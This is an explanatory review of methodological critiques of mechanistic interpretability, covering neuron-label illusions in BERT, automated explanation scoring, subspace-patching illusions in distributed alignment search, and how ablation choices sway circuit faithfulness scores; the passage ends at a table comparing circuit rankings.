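# Methodological critiques of mechanistic interpretability, 2020–2025: illusions, faithfulness and usefulness

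## What does mechanistic interpretability claim, and how did BERT's neurons mislead researchers?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by identifying which of its internal parts and computations are responsible. A neural network turns its input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. Each connection between layers has a numerical strength, called a weight. An automatic training process, not a programmer, sets the weights using large amounts of data. A network can therefore sort images or complete sentences very well even though the people who built it cannot explain how.

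A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is the number it produces on a given input. Researchers also call the whole list of numbers from a layer its activation. If a layer has 768 neurons, its activations on one sentence mark a point in a space with 768 dimensions. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, or an arrow in that space, and a single neuron is an arrow along one axis. A sentence's activation along a direction is the sum of each neuron's activation multiplied by its weight. One or more directions span a subspace. A feature is a property of the input that researchers think the network represents and uses. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism for one behaviour.

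Much of this vocabulary comes from the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill. In its founding essay, *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they called speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits that can be studied rigorously, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They wanted to study networks as biologists study organisms, making small claims that experiments could refute. They argued that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

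Their main example was a family of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves. They generated images that excited these neurons, collected the photographs that excited them most, and tested them on synthetic curves and rotated photographs. They also read the weights leading into the neurons, checked which later neurons used them, and rebuilt the detector by setting weights by hand. Few later studies have examined a neuron so thoroughly. For a more complex neuron that seemed to detect dog heads, the essay called the combination of generated images and top photographs "already quite a strong argument". It also reported neurons without any single meaning, which it called polysemantic, including one that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

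### Observing and intervening

Some of that evidence comes from observation. Researchers run many inputs through the network, record a neuron's activation and look for what the inputs with the highest activations have in common. Other methods intervene by changing an activation and checking how the output changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces an activation on one input with its value from a second input chosen to differ in a known way.

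Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give an example. Suppose a language model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024, and someone proposes that a certain neuron represents the year. One runs the model on the same sentence with 2000 in place of 2023, records the neuron's activation, and puts that value into the run on 2023. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron may well correlate with years, but the model does not rely on it for this task. Observation alone can establish only that a network encodes some information, whereas an intervention bears on whether the network uses it. (Interventions have a trap of their own: patching a subspace can change the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use.)

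An explanation of a neural network is plausible if it convinces readers, and faithful if it accurately describes the computation the network performs. Researchers call a result an interpretability illusion if it looks like a clear explanation of a network but misdescribes it.

### Neuron 221

The phrase "interpretability illusion" comes from a study of BERT, a 2018 language model that converts sentences into lists of numbers for other programs to use. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google Research (2021) looked for neurons with a readable meaning. They ran a large collection of sentences through the model, picked a neuron in the final layer and read the sentences that activated it most.

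The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, which might suggest that the neuron responds to song titles. The top sentences from Wikipedia instead opened with a date and reported an event: a football club's talks about a stadium, a pilot ramming a bomber in 1940, a new recording contract for Queen. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters pulling a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat. All three results came from the same model, with no further training.

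To find out how common this was, the team used 624,712 sentences from four datasets (Quora questions, question-answering passages from Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels). They represented each sentence by the 768 final-layer activations at a special marker that BERT places at the start of its input. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and recorded any property the sentences shared. Each set held the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences picked at random. Annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random.

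| What the ten sentences were | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Mean number of sentences fitting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

Annotators agreed on the patterns far more often than they did for random sentences, so the patterns were not purely imagined. But they were unstable, and each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

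The table's results for random directions undermine the test as much as those for neuron 221. A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons, and there is no reason to expect training to have given it a meaning of its own. Yet its top sentences looked just as meaningful as those of a real neuron. Finding a pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron is a special unit of the network, because the same procedure yields a pattern for nearly any direction. The test cannot distinguish a meaningful direction from an arbitrary one, though this does not show that BERT's neurons are meaningless. A study restricted to neurons would not have revealed this problem, however many datasets it used.

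### Where the patterns came from

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. One is that each of the four datasets covers a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could identify from the activations which dataset most sentences came from, so the datasets occupy largely separate regions of activation space. The Quora sentence and the novel sentence farthest along a given direction may therefore be far apart and unrelated.

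That explains why the patterns change, but not why they appear at all. The team attributes their appearance to local clustering. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences farthest along any direction tend to be similar. To check this, the team compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two distributions overlapped more for directions that annotators had found meaningful than for the rest (0.026 against 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1). The difference is statistically significant across all the data, but the overlaps are small, and the difference is not significant in two of the four datasets individually. Unusual sentences also contribute. The most outlying 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of the top-ten places in that dataset, although the illusion persisted after the team removed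 them.

Annotator error is the remaining source of the illusion. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another reported 1.6, which suggests that some patterns reflected the annotator more than the sentences.

The study distinguishes three ways in which a model might represent a concept. With a global concept, sentences about it become more common as one moves in a particular direction from any starting point. A dataset-level concept also has such a direction, but only within the region that a particular dataset occupies. A local concept is a cluster of related sentences, such as sentences about mathematics, with no direction that leads steadily towards more of them. Researchers cannot distinguish the three from top-ten lists, since all of them can produce ten similar sentences.

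A different test did find global directions in BERT. For each neuron, the team sorted sentences into five equal groups by activation and counted how often a given word occurred in each. By chance, the five counts would rise or fall steadily in 2 of 120 possible orders, or 1.7% of cases. Within single datasets, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend. Only 1.9% did so in all four datasets, but this is still far above chance, because four independent coincidences would occur less than once in a million pairs. The words with the most such trends were common ones like "can", "is" and "are". So a weaker version of the Distill claim that features correspond to directions still holds, but a handful of top examples is not a reliable way to identify the feature.

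The evidence is limited to one model and one way of summarising a sentence as numbers, with only an informal look at two earlier layers. The sample is also small. The neuron sets for the four datasets add up to exactly 25, so the number of different neurons compared across datasets was probably lower. The team did not intervene on any neuron.

Researchers also learn little from ten sentences out of many thousands about how a neuron behaves over the rest of its range. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, used gradient ascent to construct artificial inputs for 924 BERT neurons and reached a mean activation of 42.5. The real word that most activated each neuron reached only 1.3 on average, about 3% of that. This gap has limited significance because the artificial inputs resemble no real word, BERT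 never receives them in use, and the experiment tested only single words. In practice, the neglected activations that matter are the moderate ones on everyday text.

### Automated explanations

Since 2023, language models have taken over much of the annotators' work. One model reads text excerpts that activate a neuron and writes a description, and a model then predicts the neuron's activations from the description alone. The description scores higher the more closely these predictions match the neuron's actual activations. Steven Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 this way to describe about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL.

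Huang and colleagues audited 300 of the best-scoring descriptions. Neurons activated on 64% of the strings their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only half of the strings that activated the neurons. A neuron labelled as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The score had missed such errors because it used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five random. If a neuron responds only to "2000" but is labelled "2000 and 2001", the mistake shows only when a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the five random excerpts have about a 0.5% chance of revealing the mistake. On most tasks, patching the neurons whose descriptions of a concept scored best changed the output no more reliably than patching random neurons.

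Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that the weakness is built into the method. If a neuron fires only on pictures of dogs and cats, every picture that activates it shows both a pet and an animal, so someone who checks only the top pictures must give "pet" and "animal" the same perfect score. Ruling out "animal" requires pictures of other animals, such as bears and flamingos, on which the neuron does not fire. Of the 18 evaluation metrics tested, 13 failed at least one simple test of whether the score drops when a label becomes much too broad or too narrow. The metrics that failed included scoring on a mixture of top and random excerpts.

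The obvious remedy is a more varied dataset, and Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) argue in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* that this may be enough in their case. They studied neurons whose output weights match one particular word, using prompts from the Pile, which mixes code, books and academic writing. The top prompts for each neuron they examined came from at least two parts of the Pile. They also ablated the attention heads (components that move information between words) that their explanations described, and the predicted word's probability fell more on prompts where the head was active. The effect was small, and they concede that they looked only at maximum activations.

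*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), the closest recent counterpart to the BERT experiment, suggests that using varied text does not solve the problem. The researchers examined features from sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They explained and scored the same features, about 250 per experiment, on four text collections and on repeated random draws of excerpts from one collection. Average scores barely moved, but the rankings of individual features changed substantially. Under a score based on predicted activations, the ten best-explained features on the Pile and the ten best on C4, both general web text, overlapped less than two random lists would. On three of the four scores, rankings were no more stable across fresh draws from a single collection. Rewording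 an explanation mostly left the ranking intact.

This result differs somewhat from the illusion. The wording of the explanations stayed similar even where scores diverged, according to two automatic but fairly coarse measures, and a feature that scores differently on computer code and on Wikipedia may just be specialised. But on this evidence, a researcher who selects the ten clearest features for further study is choosing largely by chance.

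Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a more recent version of the control with random directions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, especially with larger models, the automated explanations scored about as well as those for the trained originals. Many of these explanations may even be true, since features of the randomised models tended to respond to one or a few specific words, which is easy to describe correctly. A high score therefore shows that a description fits the feature, but not whether the feature reflects anything the model learned.

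Researchers who look for counterexamples to a feature's label tend to find them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, a contrast that earlier work had read as a sign of reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserting a few associated words into text without any reasoning activated between 45% and 90% of the features. For each of the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning passages that activated the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. Their definition of a reasoning feature is strict, and a model might well spread reasoning over many features, so the result is stronger evidence against labels on single features than against the model reasoning at all.

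Newer explainers build such a check into their evaluation by generating text from an explanation and measuring whether it activates the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that an existing method had labelled "third-person singular verbs", but text written to match that label failed to activate it. The new method correctly identified the actual trigger, the word "Hates" in film titles. This is one of two cases that the developers chose to show their method's strengths. Finding text that activates a feature also does not show which other inputs might activate it.

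## If changing an internal direction changes the output, does the model use that direction?

Researchers can patch a single neuron, but a feature may be spread across many neurons, none of which carries it alone. They therefore also patch directions. Suppose some part of a network produces the activation a on one input and b on another, and v is a direction of length 1. To patch from a into b along v, one moves b along v until it reaches as far in that direction as a does:

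patched activation = b + (v·a − v·b) v

Here v·a is the activation of a along v, the weighted sum described earlier. The part of b at right angles to v stays the same.

There are infinitely many directions to try, so *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used an automatic search called distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm a network follows. For a network that judges whether w = x has the same truth value as y = z, the hypothesis might be that it works out each equality separately and then compares them. The hypothesis predicts what the network should output if one of those intermediate results were replaced with its value from another input. Without changing the network's weights, DAS uses gradient descent to find a subspace where patching produces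 the predicted outputs. The score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), is the share of patches that produce the predicted output. DAS reached 100% on this task and on one about word meanings, and did at least as well as a search over groups of whole neurons.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions in a model's activations that have the expected effect on the output when patched. Since 2023, researchers have disputed whether the model itself uses the directions DAS finds.

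### The illusion in a toy network

A patch along a direction works only if the two inputs produce different activations along it and a change along it affects the output. A direction that the network uses has both properties. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) pointed out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the sum of two unrelated directions can also have both. One direction varies with the input but is causally disconnected, meaning nothing later in the network depends on it. The other is dormant, meaning it could change the output but hardly varies between inputs.

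The toy network has one input x, three hidden units and one output. The input weights are (1,0,1), so the hidden activation is (x, 0, x). The output weights are (0,2,1), so the output is the third unit plus twice the second, which equals x. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant and the third carries the signal.

Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the third unit changes the hidden activation from (1,0,1) to (1,0,5), and the output becomes 5, as expected. Patching along the direction (1,1,0)/√2, which leaves out the third unit, also gives an output of 5. The activation along this direction is 5/√2 for the input of 5 and 1/√2 for the input of 1. The difference, 4/√2, multiplied by the direction gives (2,2,0), and adding this to (1,0,1) gives (3,2,1). The output is therefore 2×2 + 1 = 5, although the third unit is still 1. The patch has turned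 a difference in the disconnected unit into activity in the dormant one, which is always zero when the network runs normally. Patching either of those units alone would not have changed the output.

### Names in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model using indirect object identification (IOI), the task of ending a sentence such as "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed some milk to" with the name that has appeared only once, "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had proposed a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small. In their account, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use the signal to copy the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. The MLP of layer 8, a block of neurons that processes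 each word position separately, lies between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little to the task.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in the neurons of this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, so a successful patch should make the model answer "John". They measured the logit difference, the logarithm of the odds of the right name against the repeated one. It averages about 3.3, or odds of about 27 to 1. A fall of 100% would make the two names equally likely on average, and a larger fall would make the wrong name more likely. The test sentences used names and templates that did not appear in training.

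The MLP has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space cannot affect the output. The researchers could therefore remove the part of the direction that has no effect and patch along the rest.

| What they patched | MLP: fall in logit difference | MLP: IIA | Residual stream: fall in logit difference | Residual stream: IIA |
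|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, a single direction moved the odds a long way, even though patching all 3,072 neurons slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the effect also disappeared without the part that nothing later in the network reads. In the residual stream, the three figures are similar. (No direction there is disconnected from everything later, so the team removed the part that three of the name-copying heads ignore.)

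Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry the order of the names and cancel each other out. If it did, patching one of them would reveal something real that patching the whole MLP would hide. But when they gave the MLP random weights, DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the result depends more on where the MLP is than on what it learned. Their argument also implies that nearly every MLP between two parts that communicate through the residual stream will contain such a direction, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs took part. They recommend running DAS on the residual stream, which no signal at that word position can bypass, and looking for evidence beyond the change in output. Some later work has followed this advice. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*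 (2025) patches subspaces of the residual stream chosen for their independence from one another, not for the effect of patching them.

### Editing facts where they are not stored

The illusion may also explain why *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found no statistical correlation between the layers that causal tracing identified and the layers where edits to a model's knowledge succeeded. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching meant to show where a model recalls a fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues had used it to choose which layers to edit with their method, ROME, which changes a fact through a rank-one edit to the output weights of one MLP. The edit adds a matrix built from two vectors. One matches the activation for the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and the other pushes the model towards a new answer, such as Rome.

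Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention on a single direction in the MLP. Without the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention raised the new answer's probability by less than a thousandth of the largest possible increase. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that does not store the fact. A successful edit is not enough to infer that the fact was stored in that layer, though this is no objection to editing itself, which is meant to alter the model.

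### The reply from the developers of DAS

All five developers of DAS helped write a response. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that removing the disconnected part also makes directions that both sides accept look like illusions. Its example is the toy network, where the accepted direction is the third unit, (0,0,1). Since the output is a single weighted sum, only the part of a direction along (0,2,1) matters. For (0,0,1) this part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along it raises the output by 0.8 instead of 4, so the accepted direction keeps only 20% of its effect.

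The calculation is correct, but Wu and colleagues did not repeat it for the supposedly illusory direction, (1,1,0)/√2. The part of that direction that affects the output is about (0, 0.57, 0.28), which raises the output by 1.6, or 40% of the original effect. The illusory direction therefore does better on the test than the accepted one.

Both percentages also depend on using vectors shorter than length 1, whereas the code of Makelov and colleagues rescales each part to length 1. With rescaling, both parts become (0,2,1)/√5, and patching along that direction gives an output of 5, so both directions keep 100% of their effect. This contradicts a footnote's claim in the reply that rescaling would make the accepted direction look even worse. The test does not single out the illusory direction with or without rescaling.

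This is less of a problem for the GPT-2 result, because the MLP in GPT-2 Small can affect up to 768 dimensions of the residual stream. In a network with only one output, the relevant parts of all directions lie along the same line, so the test cannot distinguish between them. Makelov and colleagues also concede that the distinction is artificial in their toy example. If the axes of the hidden layer are rotated, (1,1,0)/√2 becomes the unit that carries the signal, and the other two become a disconnected unit and a dormant one. In GPT-2, the equivalent rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of the residual stream. The word "illusion" is therefore justified only if the MLP is a meaningful unit of explanation. Makelov and colleagues argue that it is, because attention heads and MLPs have tended to do different jobs in the circuits studied so far.

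Wu and colleagues agree that the effect will be common in MLPs, but see all of it as an ordinary geometric fact about how networks represent information. A network's activations vary in many directions that later layers ignore, and there is no reason why its real representations should exclude those directions.

They also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The model completes the IOI task correctly 91.6% of the time, so they take an IIA of 4.2% to mean that the method found nothing. They distrust the logit difference because it can halve without any change in behaviour, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. But in that example the model is already nearly undecided. Starting from odds of 27 to 1, a 46.7% fall in the logit difference leaves odds of about 6 to 1, a substantial change for one direction in one layer. The reply's own experiments also show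 that a low IIA does not rule out a real contribution. DAS scored 0% on each attention head of layer 8 separately, including the two heads whose removal from the full set lowered the score most. Even so, a researcher who judged the MLP direction by its IIA would not have been misled by it.

The reply is most convincing about the experiment on facts. Makelov and colleagues had trained a separate direction for each of 40 pairs of facts and tested it on the same pair. Each direction only had to force one particular answer and probably would not work for any other fact. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) partly accept this in the conference version of the original paper, which Geiger co-authored. They write that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. The IOI experiment does not have this weakness, since its test sentences were new.

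### A reference that involves no training

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. This avoids the question of which parts are disconnected. Patching the whole activation requires no training, so it can only transfer what the network itself computed. They prove that when an activation is split into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching each direction add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the remaining directions together push the output the opposite way.

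In the toy network this holds exactly. Patching from input 5 into input 1 raises the output by 4 along (0,0,1), raises it by 4 along (1,1,0)/√2, and lowers it by 4 along (1,−1,0)/√2. The total is 4, the same as for patching the whole hidden layer. Patching the first two units together, as one component, has no effect, although patching only the direction (1,1,0)/√2 within them raises the output by 4. GPT-2's MLP shows the same pattern, with an effect of −8% for patching the whole MLP and 46.7% for patching one direction in it.

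Tanyel and Ayvaz tested fourteen models of up to 32 billion parameters. At the last activation before the output, patching the direction learned by DAS with its usual training objective had a larger effect than patching the whole activation on almost all tasks. In one small model that judged film reviews, the effect was three times as large. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, training DAS to match the network's own effect instead of maximizing the effect. Even the accepted residual-stream direction in the IOI experiment has a somewhat inflated effect when compared with the whole-activation patch, at 140.7% against 123.6%.

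### How common is the problem?

Patching often produces activations that the network would never produce by itself. For example, if a network's activations fill a circle of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of (r,0) with the vertical coordinate of (0,r) gives (r,r), which is outside the circle. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found departures from the network's natural activations with all three common methods they tested, including a variant of DAS.

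A departure is harmless for most purposes if later layers ignore it. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on natural inputs. In their example, a unit computes h1 + h2 − h3 − h4 and outputs zero if the result is negative. It outputs zero for every natural input of either class. To turn an input of class B, with activation (0,0,1,0), into one of class A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The patched activation is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit outputs 0.5. This output alone switches the network's answer to A, even though the unit plays no role when the network recognises a real A.

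Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being made. Someone who only wants to control the output may not mind if the intervention works through a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues reduced departures by adding a penalty to the training of DAS, and its accuracy did not fall, but they had no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made the question testable by planting hidden pathways in four language models (GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B). They set each planted unit's threshold just above the highest value reached on any of their prompts, so the pathways stayed silent until an intervention set them off. Switching the pathways off then showed which successful patches had depended on them. One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When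 DAS was trained on a model with planted pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on this task got more than half of their effect from those pathways. These figures are for pathways visible in single units, because they switch on a silent unit or drive a neuron outside its normal range. On a grammar task, the share ranged from 0.2% to 76%.

So DAS will often use a shortcut if one exists. The experiment cannot show how often shortcuts arise naturally, since Liu and Chen chose how many to plant and how strong to make them. Checking how far a patched activation lies from natural ones is not enough to detect shortcuts. On the gender task, patches that worked through planted pathways tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. A penalty on unnatural activity in later layers helped more, cutting the share of DAS successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all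 to under 5%, but Liu and Chen tried it only on GPT-2.

A detector for unmodified models reruns a successful patch while holding later neurons within the ranges seen in natural runs with the same answer. It flags the patch if this restriction reduces the margin between the two answers by more than the margin typical of natural runs. The detector flagged at most 0.8% of the successful patches from standard methods, including DAS, in GPT-2 and Pythia, and none in Qwen2.5-7B.

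The exception came from a restricted version of DAS, which could not use the direction it would normally find or the directions along which activations vary most. On the grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, the detector flagged 49 of 154 successes with one of these high-variance directions excluded and 47 of 155 with four excluded, about 30% in each case. The flagged patches drove normally active neurons beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because, without a planted pathway, the mechanism can't be confirmed as wrong. The restricted search succeeded on only about 6% of attempts, so this is not a typical use of DAS.

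The low rates elsewhere are only partly reassuring. In models with planted pathways, the detector caught 80% to 94% of the successes that came from the wrong mechanism when single neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. It also checks only MLP neurons at the last word of the prompt, so it misses pathways that run through attention heads or other positions. Liu and Chen patched only the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had recommended as safer, so their results do not show how often DAS goes wrong inside an MLP.

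## Can tests of faithfulness approve the wrong circuit or algorithm?

A proposed circuit implies that the rest of the model does not matter for the behaviour, so researchers usually test it by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. For the IOI task, the usual score is

faithfulness = 100% × (logit difference with only the circuit intact) / (logit difference of the full model)

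The circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed for GPT-2 Small scored 87%.

### Three ways to remove a component

The score depends on what replaces the activations outside the circuit. There are three common choices.

| Ablation | Replacement | Question it answers | How it can put the model in an unnatural state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Does the task need anything this part supplies, including what is the same for every input? | Zero may be far from any value the part normally takes |
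| Mean | The part's average over a set of inputs | Does the task need the information that varies between these inputs? | The average may match no real input |
| Resample | The part's value on another input | The same, but with the part's usual spread of values | The value is natural, but may contradict what other parts carry |

Every IOI sentence, for example, should be completed with a name. Mean and resample ablation preserve that information because all the sentences share it, whereas zero ablation destroys it. A circuit tested with zero ablation must therefore include the components that establish that a name comes next.

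*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the case for resampling. It argues that when researchers call a component unimportant, they usually mean that its activation carries no relevant information about the current input, not that the model would work equally well with the component deleted. Replacing the activation with one from a random other input keeps the component's usual range of values and breaks only the link to the current input.

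Causal scrubbing tests a complete explanation, including what each component is supposed to compute. Suppose a model judges whether either of the first two numbers in a list is greater than 3, and the explanation says that component A checks the first number. A should compute the same result for the lists (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so swapping its activations between them should not reduce the model's performance. The method works backwards from the output, simultaneously makes every kind of swap the explanation permits, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

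On a small model that checks whether brackets balance, the team's explanation kept 84% to 88% of the performance when they specified only part of it, and 72% when they specified all of it. The team also tested a simple account of induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by predicting B after "A B … A". This account kept 35% of the performance, and reached 86% only after the team added several pathways. One of the authors conceded a few months later that it was unclear what such percentages meant. In a later review, co-author Buck Shlegeris wrote that these results had led the team to abandon interpretability, and that he was glad they had.

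A high score would not have shown that the explanation was correct either. If two properties always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing cannot show which one a component detects. An explanation can also score higher by leaving out components. Some heads in GPT-2 make the correct name less likely in the IOI task, and an explanation that ignores them may overstate how much the other heads achieve.

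### How much the details matter

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that no two of seven earlier studies used the same ablation method. They also retested the IOI circuit with small changes to the method. Resample ablation gave lower faithfulness scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every word position gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions the circuit leaves out. Ablating individual connections gave higher scores than ablating whole components. Some variants scored above 100% and others below 0%. The variant closest to the original hypothesis, which ablates connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

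Faithfulness scores even depend on whether researchers average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives their circuit substantially higher scores. Scores on single prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can have a good average score and still behave quite unlike the model on many prompts.

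Some of this variation is legitimate, because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that a program called Tracr had compiled from known code, so nobody had to guess the right circuit. The model outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The connection is needed under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling, which preserves it. An earlier comparison of circuit-finding methods had tested methods based on resampling against the zero-ablation circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the correct answer instead, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

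That defence does not cover the order of averaging or the number of sentences used to compute a mean. Both also changed the score, but nobody who reports a faithfulness of 87% means to make a claim about either.

### Too much damage, or too little

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways an ablation can do damage. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing gives later components misleading information, either by making one input look like another or by creating a combination of values that did not occur in training. Only the damage from deletion reflects how much the model needs the component.

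Their method replaces the component's activation with the constant that keeps the model's outputs closest to the original on average. A constant carries no information about the particular input, so the replacement deletes everything the component encoded about it. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement does the average damage of the constants it might pick, and none of those does less than the best constant. Any additional damage from replacing the activation with zero, its mean or a resampled value must therefore be spoofing.

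In the IOI task, optimal ablation of the median component did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zeros, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as using the mean. By this standard, most of a typical component's apparent importance came from the replacement value. Resampling, which Redwood Research had argued for, inflated importance more than the mean did. Even the best constant may distort the model's computation somewhat, so the new figures are upper limits on the effect of deletion alone. Researchers have since used optimal ablation elsewhere, and *MIB* (Mueller and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes it as an option for finding circuits.

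Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) reports that after one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it to cope with losses. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same for individual attention heads, especially in later layers, although the repair was incomplete. If a head directly adds 2 to the score of the right word, and ablating it lowers that score by only 0.5, later components have made up the other 1.5. Someone who looked only at the output would credit the head with a quarter of its direct effect.

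### When the worse circuit gets the better score

These problems would matter little if faithfulness scores still ranked circuits correctly. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured each circuit's faithfulness by how close its output probabilities were to the full model's. On separate prompts, they then measured its behaviour, which for most tasks meant how often it gave the same answer as the full model. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the worse behaviour had the higher faithfulness.

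Some circuits came from swapping components in and out of published circuits. Others came from running four automated search methods (EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP) on four language-model tasks. In one task, Greater-Than, the model has to complete a range of years with a later year. The table gives the share of pairs misranked under each ablation and, in brackets, the average loss in behaviour, in percentage points, from choosing the higher-scoring circuit in those pairs.

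| Circuits compared | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited IOI circuits | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Edited Greater-Than circuits | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Found by EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| Found by ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Found by Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

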